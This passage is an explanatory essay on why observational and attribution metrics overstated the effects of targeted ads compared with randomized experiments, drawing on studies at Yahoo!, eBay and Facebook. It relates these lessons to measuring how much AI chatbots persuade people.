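# Why Observational Metrics Overstated the Effects of Targeted Ads, and What That Means for Measuring AI Persuasion

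## What it means for an ad or a chatbot to change behaviour

Targeted advertising means showing an ad to the people who seem most likely to respond to it, based on information such as their age, searches and past purchases. Online platforms can link the ads a person saw to what that person later bought, and for years advertisers judged their campaigns by counting the sales that followed. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now have a similar problem in measuring how much a conversation with a model changes what people believe or do.

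An ad or a chatbot changes behaviour when people act differently from how they would have acted without it. A shopper who saw an ad for running shoes and then bought a pair may already have had the shoes in her basket. A voter who likes a tax more after talking to a chatbot may have been growing more favourable to it all week. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the ad or the conversation. The incremental effect, or incrementality, is the difference between what people did and what the same people would have done in that case. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2026) treats incrementality as the quantity an advertiser should care about.

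### Two outcomes, one of them invisible

Statisticians define an ad's effect on a person as Y(1) − Y(0), the difference between two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what the person does if the ad reaches them, and Y(0) is what the same person does if it doesn't. For a purchase, each outcome is 1 if the person buys and 0 if they don't. The effect on someone who would buy either way is 1 − 1 = 0, however many times they clicked the ad.

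Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. People usually get round it by making assumptions. When you flick a switch and the lamp comes on, you conclude that the switch did it because you are confident the lamp would otherwise have stayed dark. That kind of assumption is much less safe for shoppers in December or voters in the last week of a campaign. Statisticians instead estimate an average effect, learning about Y(1) from some people and Y(0) from others. The accuracy of that estimate depends on what put each person in one group or the other.

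The obvious comparison takes the average outcome of people who saw the ad and subtracts the average outcome of people who didn't. Write E[ ] for an average:

observed difference = E[Y(1) | exposed] − E[Y(0) | unexposed]

Now subtract and add back E[Y(0) | exposed], the rate at which the exposed people would have bought with no ad. The total stays the same, but it falls into two parts:

effect on the exposed = E[Y(1) | exposed] − E[Y(0) | exposed]

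selection bias = E[Y(0) | exposed] − E[Y(0) | unexposed]

observed difference = effect on the exposed + selection bias

Selection bias is the difference there would have been between the two groups if the ad had never run. The identity is algebraic and holds for any data, so more data does not help. Data on a hundred million users would give a very precise estimate of the sum, but no information about how much of it is the ad's effect and how much is selection bias.

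Selection bias can make a treatment look either better or worse than it is. *The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with hospitals. In a 2005 US health survey, 7,774 people who had spent a night in hospital during the past year rated their health at 2.79 on average, on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 90,049 people who had not been in hospital averaged 2.07. Ill people are more likely to go to hospital, which probably explains the gap better than hospitals making people ill. Such bias can completely hide a real benefit. In advertising it more often exaggerates the effect, because ad systems target likely buyers.

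### An invented campaign

Suppose a shoe shop's ad reaches 50,000 people and 2.0% of them buy, for a total of 1,000 sales. Among people the ad did not reach, 0.5% buy. Suppose we also know, though no real advertiser could, that 1.8% of the people reached, or 900, would have bought without the ad, so the ad caused the other 100 sales.

In percentage points, the observed difference is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. The effect on the exposed is 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2, and selection bias is 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3. Selection bias therefore accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the observed difference.

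Advertisers usually report such results as lift, the incremental effect as a percentage of the outcome that would have occurred without the ad. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, compute it as

lift = effect on the exposed ÷ (purchase rate of the exposed − effect on the exposed)

For the shoe shop, the lift is 0.2 ÷ 1.8, or 11%. The naive calculation uses the unexposed group in place of the counterfactual and gets 1.5 ÷ 0.5, or 300%. Its numerator is 7.5 times too big and its denominator is 3.6 times too small, so the lift comes out 27 times too high.

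Errors of this size change decisions. If the campaign cost $10,000 and the shop makes $30 on each pair, 1,000 sales look like a $20,000 profit, but only 100 of those sales were incremental, so the shop lost $7,000 on the campaign.

The naive method has been used in the advertising industry. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) quotes the president of comScore, a large supplier of advertising data, who in 2008 called measurement by this comparison "straightforward". His figures showed improvements of as much as 300% among exposed people. The three economists point out that effects this large would mean advertisers were buying far too few ads.

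### Attribution

Many advertisers skip the comparison group. They use attribution, a rule that credits an ad with a sale because the buyer saw or clicked the ad beforehand. Most advertisers are used to the last-click version, according to Google's help page for advertisers, *About attribution models*. Last-click attribution gives all the credit to the last ad the buyer clicked within a set period, often 7 or 14 days.

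Google gives the example of a customer who searches for restaurants in Tuscany, then in Florence, then for three-star ones in Florence, and finally for a particular Florence restaurant by name. She clicks one of that restaurant's ads after each search, then books. Last-click attribution credits the whole booking to the final ad. But she was already searching for the restaurant by name when she saw that ad, possibly because of the earlier ones, so the final ad may only have saved her some scrolling.

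The industry answered that complaint with multi-touch attribution, which spreads the credit over all the ads on the buyer's path. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual schemes: a linear rule that gives every ad an equal share, a time-decay rule that favours ads close to the purchase, and newer systems that learn the weights from data. Another common rule gives 40% each to the first and last ads and leaves 20% for those in between.

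These rules divide the credit for a sale, but a fixed rule can't show whether the sale needed any ad. If the shoe shop's rule counts views as well as clicks, it can split credit for all 1,000 sales among five ads, even though 900 would have happened anyway. Some accounting conventions also favour ads. Google's *Get started with attribution* explains that Google Analytics, which tracks website visitors, gives a direct visit no credit unless the buyer's whole path consists of direct visits. So if a shopper clicks an ad on Monday, then types in the shop's address on Thursday and buys, the ad gets credit for the sale.

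The underlying problem with attribution is that it works backward from a sale to find something to credit, whereas an experiment starts with the ad and measures what people do afterward. Attributed sales are still some evidence, and they can understate an ad's effect as well as overstate it, since last-click counts miss people who saw an ad, never clicked, and bought later. The distinction is also less clear in the newest systems. Google dropped several of its fixed attribution rules in November 2023, and it describes its remaining "data-driven" model as trained on randomized trials, which would give the credits some connection to incremental effects.

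### What randomization does

In a randomized controlled trial (RCT), chance decides who may receive the treatment. Selection bias is the difference between the two groups in average Y(0), where Y(0) is what a person would have done without the ad. If a coin toss forms the groups, average Y(0) is the same in both apart from luck, because the toss is unrelated to anyone's plans to buy shoes. The bias term then drops out of the identity, leaving the effect.

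Assigning people by coin toss also balances traits that nobody recorded. An analyst without an experiment can compare exposed and unexposed people of the same age and income, but cannot match them on an intention to buy that appears in no database. Random assignment balances such traits only when the groups are large. The textbook chapter *Randomized Trials* explains that tossing a coin between two students proves nothing, because the two may differ in a dozen ways, while two large groups formed this way will contain much the same mix of people.

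An experimenter also has to choose what the control group gets, and the measured effect depends on that choice. Holland insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. In the Facebook experiments that Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues analyzed, whenever the campaign's ad would have won the automatic auction for a space on a control user's screen, the platform showed the runner-up instead. The experiments therefore compared the campaign with the ads people would have seen without it, which is the comparison advertisers need, rather than with a blank space.

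### Assigned to the ad, or reached by it

Researchers can randomly choose who is eligible to see an ad, but they cannot make those people look at it. Someone on holiday may never open the site. Comparing only the people in the test group who saw the ad with the whole control group would reintroduce selection bias, because people who were online that week differ from people who weren't.

The remedy is to compare everyone by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they saw the ad. Suppose the shoe shop randomly assigns 200,000 people, half to a test group and half to a control group. The ad reaches half of the test group.

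| | Test group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Sales among the 50,000 people the ad reaches, or would have reached | 1,000 | 900 |
| Sales among the other 50,000 | 250 | 250 |
| All sales | 1,250 | 1,150 |
| Purchase rate | 1.25% | 1.15% |

The difference of 0.10 percentage points is the intent-to-treat effect, the effect of being assigned to the ad whether or not it arrived. It is diluted because half the test group never saw the ad. Dividing it by the share of the test group that the ad reached (0.10 ÷ 0.5) gives 0.2 points. This is the complier average causal effect, the effect on people who receive the treatment because of their assignment, and it matches the true effect in the original example. The shop can calculate it from the bottom row and the share reached, without knowing who in the control group would have seen the ad.

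Dilution can be severe. Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016) reported an intent-to-treat effect of 0.012 percentage points for one retailer's campaign. A quarter of the test group saw the ads, so the effect per person reached was about 0.045 points.

The division assumes that assignment has no effect on people who never see the ad. This is plausible when users don't know they are in an experiment. The same calculation also works when some of the control group get the treatment another way. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for the chance to apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Many winners never enrolled, and about 14% of the losers had Medicaid anyway. Winning raised coverage by 26 percentage points and the share of people reporting good health by 3.9 points. Dividing 3.9 by 0.26 gives an effect of about 15 points for those who got coverage because they won.

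Experimental results are noisy. In the shoe shop's trial, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the groups by about 0.05 points, half the size of the effect. Lewis, Rao and Reiley give a more realistic case, based on typical figures from retail experiments at Yahoo!. Customers spend $7 on average over two weeks, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the amounts are spread) of $75, and a profitable campaign adds 35 cents. A trial with 200,000 customers would miss that gain about three times in four, while one with two million would usually detect it. An analyst without an experiment is worse off, because the ad explains only about five millionths of the variation in spending, and a hidden difference between the groups that explained one ten-thousandth would obscure the ad's effect.

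### From selling to persuading

An AI persuasion evaluation tests how much a model changes people's beliefs or actions, or how often it uses particular techniques to try to change them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. A shop assistant manipulates a customer by inventing a sale that ends tonight, but not by pointing out a real flaw in a rival's shoe. Developers have begun to report on persuasion and manipulation by their models in the documents they publish with new releases, and the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques where they cause, or are likely to cause,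 significant harm. The DeepMind researchers measure a model's propensity to manipulate by counting how often it uses manipulative techniques in its messages. They also measure efficacy, which is how much the model changes what people believe or do, and this requires a counterfactual. Across nine experiments with 10,101 participants, some people discussed a question of policy, money or health with a model instructed to push one side, while a control group read information cards slanted the same way. Efficacy in these experiments is therefore the effect of the conversation beyond that of one-sided reading, and it includes changes the model brought about by honest argument.

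## How targeting makes ads look more effective than they are

In the hypothetical shoe shop campaign, 1.8% of the people the ad reached would have bought without it, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. Such gaps usually build up in stages, between the advertiser's first instructions and the ad appearing on someone's phone.

### The path of one ad

Suppose the shop advertises on Facebook. It chooses an audience, say women aged 18 to 54, and a goal, such as clicks or purchases. When one of these women opens the app, Facebook automatically auctions an ad space in her feed. Gordon and colleagues explain that the delivery system raises or lowers an advertiser's bid according to how likely someone like her is to do what that advertiser wants. The shop wins, and she sees its ad for the shoes. Later she buys a pair, and code on the shop's order-confirmation page reports the purchase to Facebook,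 whether or not she clicked the ad.

The shop's ad reached a shopper only if she fit the shop's description, she was online, Facebook's model rated her a good prospect, and no other advertiser outbid the shop for her. If someone didn't see the ad, at least one of these conditions wasn't met, and each of them can be related to how likely a person is to buy shoes without seeing the ad.

### Activity bias

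People who browse more on a given day are more likely to see any particular ad, and also more likely to search, click, sign up and buy. Lewis and colleagues call the resulting overestimate of an ad's effect "activity bias", and they demonstrated it in three experiments at Yahoo!, first published in 2011. In each experiment, they began by ignoring the control group to see what an analyst without one would have concluded.

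One experiment used a one-day campaign for a national brand on yahoo.com. People who saw the ad made about twice as many searches related to the brand that day as they normally did. A randomly chosen control group saw an irrelevant ad instead, and their searches for the brand rose almost as much. The difference between the two groups was 5.1%. Nearly all of the increase occurred because people who see an ad on Yahoo! are using the internet that day, which makes them more likely to search for anything, including the brand.

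The economists then recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays for small online tasks, and showed them a video promoting Yahoo!'s own sites. A control group watched a political ad. Visits to Yahoo! rose sharply that day in both groups, and the video's effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants saw the ad on a site unrelated to Yahoo!, so the problem isn't limited to people who see an ad and then search on the same company's pages.

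The remaining experiment measured new accounts at an online brokerage that competed with the advertiser. People were much more likely to open an account there on the day they saw the advertiser's ad than on other days, and the same pattern appeared in the control group, who saw irrelevant ads. Without that control group, the campaign would have seemed to send customers to a competitor.

Comparing each person with herself a week earlier controls for her age, income and tastes, but not for how active she was online that day. Lewis and colleagues suggest checking whether the ad also seems to affect something it couldn't plausibly affect. If an ad for a film appears to raise searches for "car rental", the method is picking up general online activity rather than an effect of the ad. Passing the check is only mildly reassuring, because the ad may have been shown to people selected for their interest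 in the product, and the check wouldn't detect that.

Activity bias can also make a good campaign look harmful. In 2007, two of the same economists ran an experiment on about 1.6 million existing customers of a large retailer. Customers who used Yahoo! heavily tended to buy less from the retailer, with or without ads. The experiment estimated that the ads raised sales by nearly 5%, though this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Comparing people in the test group who saw the ads with those who didn't suggested that the ads had reduced sales by three times as much, and this misleading result was highly statistically significant.

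### Choosing people who would buy anyway

Advertisers target likely buyers. Retargeting, for example, shows a shop's ads to people who have recently visited its site, many of whom were about to buy. As a campaign runs, Facebook's delivery system also learns which kinds of people meet the advertiser's goal and shows the ad to more of them. So even if a shop adjusts its figures for its own targeting rules, it hasn't accounted for how Facebook selects who sees the ad.

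Targeting usually inflates an ad's apparent effect, but not always. If a shop sets clicks as the goal and then counts purchases, the system will show the ad to people who are likely to click, and Gordon and colleagues note that such people may be less likely to buy. A randomized control group remains valid in either case, because Facebook gives bids for control users the same extra weight as bids for users in the test group.

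Farahat and Bailey (2011), in *How Effective Is Targeted Advertising?*, measured how much of the apparent gain from targeting comes from who is chosen to see the ads. They used 22 campaigns on Yahoo!'s front page in which two advertisers shared a day's visitors. One advertiser's ad appeared on even-numbered seconds and the other's on odd-numbered seconds, so which ad a visitor saw on any one visit was nearly random. People outside an advertiser's target category also saw its ads. The researchers recorded how many users with a single ad view later searched for terms related to the brand.

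| Share who searched, average of 22 campaigns | Saw the ad | Did not see the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted users | 0.949% | 0.923% |
| Untargeted users | 0.095% | 0.093% |

In the naive comparison, targeted users who saw the ad made ten times as many searches as untargeted users who didn't, a difference of 0.856 percentage points. The ad's effect on targeted users was 0.026 points, so selection bias accounts for the other 0.830 points, or 97% of the difference. In one drug company's campaign, targeted users who had not seen the ad were more than 160 times as likely to search as untargeted users.

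Averaged over the campaigns, the ads raised searches by 3.9% among targeted users and 4.2% among untargeted users. These averages are rough, because the effect on targeted users ranged from a 26% fall to a 31% rise across campaigns. The ads still produced more extra searches among targeted users, about 2.6 per 10,000 compared with 0.2 per 10,000 untargeted users, because targeted users searched more to begin with. In the published version of the study, Farahat and Bailey (2012) estimate that the effect on brand searches was about twice as large for targeted users, and that the naive method overestimates the lift from targeting by almost 1,000%.

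Whether targeting pays then depends on its price. The 2011 presentation has an example about lemonade, on which the seller makes $3 a glass. An untargeted ad reaches 100 people at 20 cents each, and 20 of them buy, 10 of whom would have bought anyway. A targeted ad reaches 100 people at 40 cents each, and 60 buy, 50 of whom would have bought anyway. The targeted ad costs 67 cents per sale and the untargeted one a dollar, so the targeted ad looks better. But each ad created 10 sales, worth $30. The untargeted ad cost $20 and made $10. The targeted ad cost $40 and lost $10. (The slide itself prints a $5 return for the targeted ad, which seems to be a slip.)

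### Rival bidders

Even if the shop couldn't identify likely buyers and so bid the same amount for every woman in its range, other advertisers' bids would affect who saw its ad. If a toy company bids heavily for mothers that week, fewer mothers see the shoe ad, and mothers make up a larger share of the women who missed it. The shoe ad will then look less effective than it is if mothers buy more running shoes than other women, and more effective than it is if they buy fewer.

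Gordon and colleagues describe a case in which this competition-induced selection hides an ad's effect. A maker of running watches, for example, might outbid the shop for keen runners. Some of these runners buy the watch, start running more seriously and then buy the shop's shoes. They never saw the shoe ad, so they raise the purchase rate of the unexposed group. Lewis and colleagues point out that even "untargeted" campaigns have this problem, because their ads fill the spaces that targeted advertisers left.

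### Searching for a shop by name

Customers largely determine which search ads they see by what they search for. A person who types "ebay shoes" is very likely to buy shoes on eBay however much eBay advertises. When eBay stopped buying search ads in some cities, shoppers mostly reached the site through unpaid search results instead.

Clicks on a search ad can overstate how many visits it produced, even though nobody can click on an ad that isn't there. If an ad appears 100,000 times and 0.2% of viewers click, it gets 200 clicks. For an unknown company, 200 may be about right as a count of the visits the ad produced. For a famous one, many of those visitors would otherwise have clicked the free result just below or typed in the address. But some might have gone to a competitor. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (Gordon, Jerath et al., 2020) cites research showing that competitors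 can take some of these visitors when a company doesn't advertise on searches for its own name. An ad that brings in nobody new may still keep some customers from going elsewhere, and only an experiment can show how many.

### What a system learns when advertisers pay per attributed sale

Selection also misdirects spending when the measure it biases is used to decide who sees the ads. *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2015) examines the incentives of a company that bids in ad auctions for an advertiser and earns $100 for each sale attributed to it.

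Suppose Ann and Beth each have a space for an ad on their screens. Ann has a 4% chance of buying if she sees the ad and 3% if she doesn't. Beth's chances are 2% and 0.1%. The standard bid is the chance of a sale after the ad times the $100 fee per sale, or $4 for Ann and $2 for Beth. If the highest rival bid is $3.50 in both auctions, the ad goes to Ann, and the advertiser can expect 0.04 + 0.001 = 0.041 sales. Showing it to Beth instead would give 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05 sales.

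But the bidding company would lose money on Beth. Showing her the ad costs $3.50 and brings in $2 on average, while showing it to Ann costs the same and brings in $4. The company earns its fee on Ann's purchase even though she would probably have bought anyway, so a system trained to maximize attributed sales will get better at finding people like her.

Xu and colleagues tested this at Yahoo! with five advertisers. They randomly split users into three equal groups. One group saw none of the campaign's ads, one got ads from a standard bidder, and one got ads from a bidder that based its bids on the predicted difference an ad would make. Both bidders spent the same budget and charged the same price per attributed action (a purchase or whatever else the advertiser wanted), so their numbers of attributed actions were equal by design. The last two columns show the number of actions beyond those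 in the group that saw none of the campaign's ads.

| Advertiser | Attributed actions, each bidder | Extra actions, standard bidder | Extra actions, bidder using predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 72 | 184 |
| 2 | 80 | 73 | 157 |
| 3 | 240 | 39 | 71 |
| 4 | 200 | 124 | 579 |
| 5 | 500 | 1,098 | 2,681 |
| Total | 1,070 | 1,406 | 3,672 |

The two bidders looked about equal on attributed actions, but the one using the predicted difference produced about 2.6 times as many extra actions. It also paid between 1% and 38% more for ad space, so the bidding company had a reason to prefer the standard method. The fifth advertiser accounts for most of the total, and the third advertiser's result could easily be due to chance, but all five results are in the same direction.

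*Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of new users TikTok attributed to its own paid advertising with estimates from experiments. In eight comparisons, covering two markets and two advertising channels, the attributed number was 179% to 334% higher than the experimental estimate. Roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the new users credited to ads would therefore have joined anyway. The researchers observe that crediting ads with these users rewards channels for reaching people who already wanted to join. After TikTok's teams used experiment-corrected figures to reallocate budgets, the share of attributed users who would have joined anyway fell by about 15 percentage points, though the drop could have had other causes.

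Platforms have started to offer an alternative. According to Meta documentation quoted by Social Media Today, the attribution model an advertiser picks also guides the delivery of its ads. Under standard attribution, the system optimizes for sales that will qualify for credit, while under incremental attribution it optimizes for sales that a model predicts the ad will cause. Search Engine Land's *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance* reports an average improvement of 20% among advertisers who tested the incremental option. How well that option avoids overstating an ad's effect depends on whether its predictions match experimental results.

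### Why dividing the credit doesn't help

Platforms can also manipulate last-click attribution by making their own ad appear to be the last one. *Beyond Last-Click* (2025) reports that this rule is still the industry default, and that advertisers now rely on the platforms' own reports of when each person saw or clicked an ad. A platform can therefore time its reports to win credit with little risk of discovery. Spreading credit over several ads makes this less profitable, but the ads together still get credit for the whole sale.

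A causal rule would leave a share for the sales that would have happened with no ads. *Incrementality Bidding and Attribution* (2022) gives a formula for the part that belongs to the ads:

share of credit for ads = xβ ÷ (α + xβ)

Here α is the person's expected purchases without ads, x is the number of ads they see, and β is what each ad adds. If the shoe shop's customers each saw five ads, then α is 1.8 percentage points and xβ is 0.2, so the ads together get 0.2 ÷ 2.0, or 10%, of the credit. Each ad gets 2%, compared with 20% under a linear rule.

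Xu and colleagues derive the same fraction by analyzing the bidder's incentives. They prove that a profit-seeking bidder will base its bids on an ad's incremental effect only if its credit for each sale is proportional to the share of the sale's probability that the ad added. The bidder would then get 25% of the credit for Ann's purchase and 95% for Beth's.

α is hard to find because it is again the counterfactual. Records of the ads that buyers saw don't contain it, and, for the reasons above, people who saw no ads are a poor substitute. More elaborate models have the same problem. A neural network trained on millions of customer histories may learn that people who see a retargeted ad after filling a basket nearly always buy, and so give that ad a large weight. Its predictions can be excellent even if the ad has almost no effect on purchases. Li and colleagues make this point about multi-touch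 models in general, which have become better at dividing credit along a customer's path but still rely on observational data.

### When attribution gives ads too little credit

In the test with five advertisers, the standard bidder's ads were credited with 240 of the third advertiser's actions and seem to have caused about 39. For the fifth advertiser, they were credited with 500 and caused about 1,098, so no fixed discount would correct the credited totals for both advertisers.

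Most of an ad's effect can come from purchases in physical shops or by people who never click. In the 2007 retailer experiment, the researchers estimated that 93% of the ads' effect on sales came in shops and 78% came from people who never clicked. A report that counted only online purchases after a click could have captured at most 7% of the ads' effect, even if it also wrongly credited the ads with other sales.

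Credit can also go to the wrong ad. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment in which banner ads led more people to search for the advertised brand. If those people then clicked a search ad and bought, last-click attribution would give the banner no credit. Whenever an experiment finds more new users than attribution does, Li and colleagues take it as a warning of this sort of spillover, or of missing records.

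Attribution windows also miss sales that come after they close. The retailer's ads were still raising sales weeks after the campaign ended. A longer window captures more of these sales, but it also includes more purchases that have nothing to do with the ad, and the two are hard to separate even in an experiment. Lewis and colleagues show that adding another week to an experiment makes the result clearer only if the ad's effect in that week is more than about half its average in the weeks before. If an ad has added 20 cents per customer in each of four weeks, including a fifth week in which it adds 5 cents will make the result less clear, even though the ad is still raising sales. A short window can also overstate an ad's effect, when the ad only persuades people to buy this week what they would have bought next month.

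## How far attribution and statistical adjustment missed the experimental results

The largest tests of how far an advertiser without a control group can go wrong come from eBay and Facebook.

### eBay's search ads

In 2012 eBay was bidding on more than 100 million search terms and combinations of terms. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) reports what happened when eBay switched many of these ads off. All three economists worked at eBay's research lab at the time.

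The economists began with searches that contained eBay's name. In March 2012 eBay stopped paying for ads on these searches on Microsoft's search engine and Yahoo!, but kept them on Google. Clicks from Microsoft's search engine to eBay fell by 5.6%. Most of that fall was seasonal. After the economists allowed for trends on the other search engines, the loss was about 0.5%, because almost everyone who would have clicked the ad clicked eBay's free link instead.

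When eBay repeated the test on Google that July, traffic from Google fell by 3%, but no search engine was still showing the ads for comparison. In January 2013, eBay ran a cleaner test in Germany, dropping the ads in eight of the 16 states, chosen at random. The *Supplement to "Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness"* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports no measurable effect on sales, though with so few states the test could not rule out a gain of nearly 2% from the ads. The economists also saw no new rivals bidding on eBay's name after its ads stopped, although some shops had been bidding on phrases like "ebay shoes" all along.

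Someone who searches for "used gibson les paul", an electric guitar, may not know that eBay has any, so an ad has more chance of making a difference. To test ads on searches like this, eBay used the ratings company Nielsen's division of the United States into 210 media markets. It drew 133 of them at random, split these into two groups with similar sales histories, and tossed a coin to decide which group would lose its ads. The ads stopped in 68 markets for 60 days and continued in the other 142. The economists compared the change in sales between these two sets of markets.

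Attributed sales, meaning purchases within 24 hours of a click on a Google ad, fell by more than 72% in the markets without ads. They didn't fall to zero because neither Google nor eBay can place every user in the right market. The ads increased total sales by only an estimated 0.66%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4% to 1.7%. Because matching on sales history meant the choice of markets was not fully random, Blake and colleagues also calculated the effect using only the initial random draw of 133 markets, and got about 0.2%, with an even wider margin of error.

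Clicks would have been a misleading outcome even in this experiment. More than half of the lost ad clicks did not come back through free search results, and Google had estimated from earlier experiments that 89% of ad clicks would not otherwise have happened. But a shopper may go from Google to eBay several times before buying one guitar, so eBay could lose many clicks and very few sales.

### New customers and frequent ones

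The ads did affect some people, which the average does not show. They brought in new registered users and raised purchases among people who had bought only once or twice on eBay in the previous year, but Blake and colleagues found no detectable effect among people who had bought three or more times. The ads also raised sales among people who had not bought for over a year, but had no measurable effect on those who had bought within the past two months.

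eBay spent most of its search ad money on people who didn't need persuading. Frequent buyers produced most of the ad clicks and attributed sales, and even people who bought more than 50 times a year made about 4% of their purchases after clicking an ad. The economists argue that search ads work by telling people something they don't know, and regular customers already know what eBay sells. They found no consistent pattern in the ads' effects across 378 product categories, so a shopper's familiarity with eBay seems to have mattered more than the kind of product they wanted.

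### Three estimates of eBay's return

Without an experiment, an analyst might compare revenue with ad spending across markets and days. Before the test, 10% more spending went with about 9% more revenue. This comparison overstates the ads' effect because eBay paid for each click, so its spending rose whenever more people wanted to shop there. Controlling for market and date reduces the 9% to 1.3%, but some bias remains because interest in eBay also varies within a market from day to day.

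| Method | Return on ad spending |
|---|---|
| Revenue compared with spending | 4,173% |
| The same, controlling for market and date | 1,632% |
| Experiment | −63% |

A return of −63% means that each dollar spent on ads brought in 37 cents of extra revenue, a loss of 63 cents. The 95% confidence interval runs from −124% to −3%, so the ads probably lost money, though the loss may have been small.

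The −63% is approximate because eBay did not allow the economists to publish its real accounts. They instead used public figures of $51 million a year for search ads and $2.9 billion in US revenue. A separate calculation in dollars rather than percentages gave −80%. Both results leave out whatever the new customers bought in later years. Even a large correction would leave the experimental result far from 1,632%.

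### Fifteen Facebook campaigns

These regressions were arguably crude, because they used totals for whole markets, while a platform like Facebook has detailed records of each user. Better methods had also helped in a similar case. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde showed that standard statistical methods could not reproduce the results of a job-training experiment, but newer methods later did so with the same data.

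Gordon and colleagues tested whether those newer methods would also work for ads. They took 15 US campaigns that advertisers had run as experiments on Facebook in 2015, each with 2 million to 140 million users. After calculating the experimental lift, they discarded the control group. That left the people the advertiser had targeted in the ordinary way, only some of whom had seen the ad.

The researchers then tried to make these two groups comparable, using several kinds of matching and regression and four increasingly rich sets of data. The first set held Facebook details such as age, sex, number of friends and type of phone. The second added census data on the user's neighbourhood, and the third added the user's activity on Facebook in the week before the campaign. The fourth added a score, condensed from thousands of behavioural variables, for how closely each user resembled the people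 who saw the ad.

Fourteen of the campaigns measured purchases. The table shows the lift in purchases as estimated by the experiment, by a plain comparison of exposed and unexposed people, and by a form of matching that used all the data.

| Campaign | Experiment | No adjustment | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 450% | 678% | 306% |
| 4 | 73% | 316% | 99% |
| 14 | 62% | 365% | 99% |
| 1 | 30% | 217% | 94% |
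| 3 | 8.8% | 198% | 18% |
| 11 | 8.6% | 392% | 7.1% |
| 7 | 2.7% | 131% | −35% |
| 9 | 2.4% | 4,074% | 1,724% |
| 15 | 2.4% | 126% | −13% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 138% | −15% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 377% | 37% |
| 12 | 1.2% | 233% | 81% |
| 8 | −2.9% | 179% | 33% |
| 13 | −15% | 61% | −30% |

(For campaign 7, the paper's own summary table prints 35%, but its charts show −35%.)

The unadjusted comparison overestimated the ads' effect in all 14 campaigns. Matching brought every estimate closer to the experimental result, but eight were still too high and six were too low. In eight of the 14 campaigns, the remaining gap was too large to be explained by chance. In half of the campaigns, the estimates were off by more than a factor of three whichever method the researchers used, and no method was reliably the best.

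In campaign 4, for a retailer, most of these methods estimated a lift between 74% and 100% when given all the data, which was within the experiment's confidence interval of 49% to 103%. An analyst who had checked only this campaign would have concluded that matching works. But in campaign 9, for an online shop, the experimental lift was 2.4%, and the closest estimate from any method was 1,306%. Facebook had shown that ad to only 6.6% of the people targeted, and those people bought about 40 times as often as the rest. The researchers suspect that because so few people were shown the ad, the delivery system could be very selective in choosing likely buyers.

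Richer data did not always improve the estimates either. In campaign 7, the first two sets of data gave lifts of around 20%. After each user's recent activity was added, most of the estimates showed a fall of more than 30%, although the true effect was probably a small gain. An advertiser who relied on that analysis might have cancelled the campaign, believing that it drove customers away.

The usual check on matching, which is whether the matched groups look alike, would not have made these errors obvious. After matching, exposed and unexposed people were very similar on the recorded traits, so the remaining bias presumably came from factors missing from the data. The researchers calculated how informative a missing variable would have to be to explain that bias. For campaign 4, a variable about as informative as the census data would have been enough, but for campaign 9 it would have needed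 five to ten times the explanatory power of all their data combined.

The methods did better when the outcome was registering on a site or viewing a particular page. Few people find a campaign's registration page without seeing the ad, so few registrations would have happened anyway, which leaves less room for error. Even so, for one telecom company's page views, the experiment showed a lift of 14%, while every method with the full data produced an estimate of about 250% or more.

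The 15 campaigns were unrepresentative of Facebook advertising because the researchers picked them and left out retargeting campaigns, where selection bias is probably worse. The researchers also had less information than Facebook's delivery system used. Both limits were reasons to run a larger study.

### How matching works

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analyzed 663 Facebook experiments from the winter of 2019–20, using far more data on each user. The researchers drew these at random from US experiments with at least a million people in the test group. The median experiment lasted 30 days and covered about 7.4 million people. Many measured several outcomes, which gave 1,673 comparisons. As before, the researchers ignored the control group and tried to recover the experimental result from the test group alone.

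One of their two methods was stratified propensity score matching. A propensity score is the chance that a person with certain recorded traits would see the ad. The method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict each person's chance of seeing the ad from everything recorded about them.
2. Sort people into 100 bands, so that those in the same band had nearly the same chance.
3. Within each band, subtract the purchase rate of the people who didn't see the ad from that of the people who did.
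4. Average these differences, giving each band a weight equal to its share of the people who saw the ad.

In the hypothetical shoe shop's test group of 100,000 people, half saw the ad. Of those who saw it, 2.0% bought, compared with 0.5% of those who didn't. In this example, the shop's data can sort people into only two bands.

| Chance of seeing the ad | Saw the ad | Did not see it | Difference |
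|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 of 10,000 bought (0.8%) | 120 of 40,000 bought (0.3%) | 0.5 points |
| 80% | 920 of 40,000 bought (2.3%) | 130 of 10,000 bought (1.3%) | 1.0 point |

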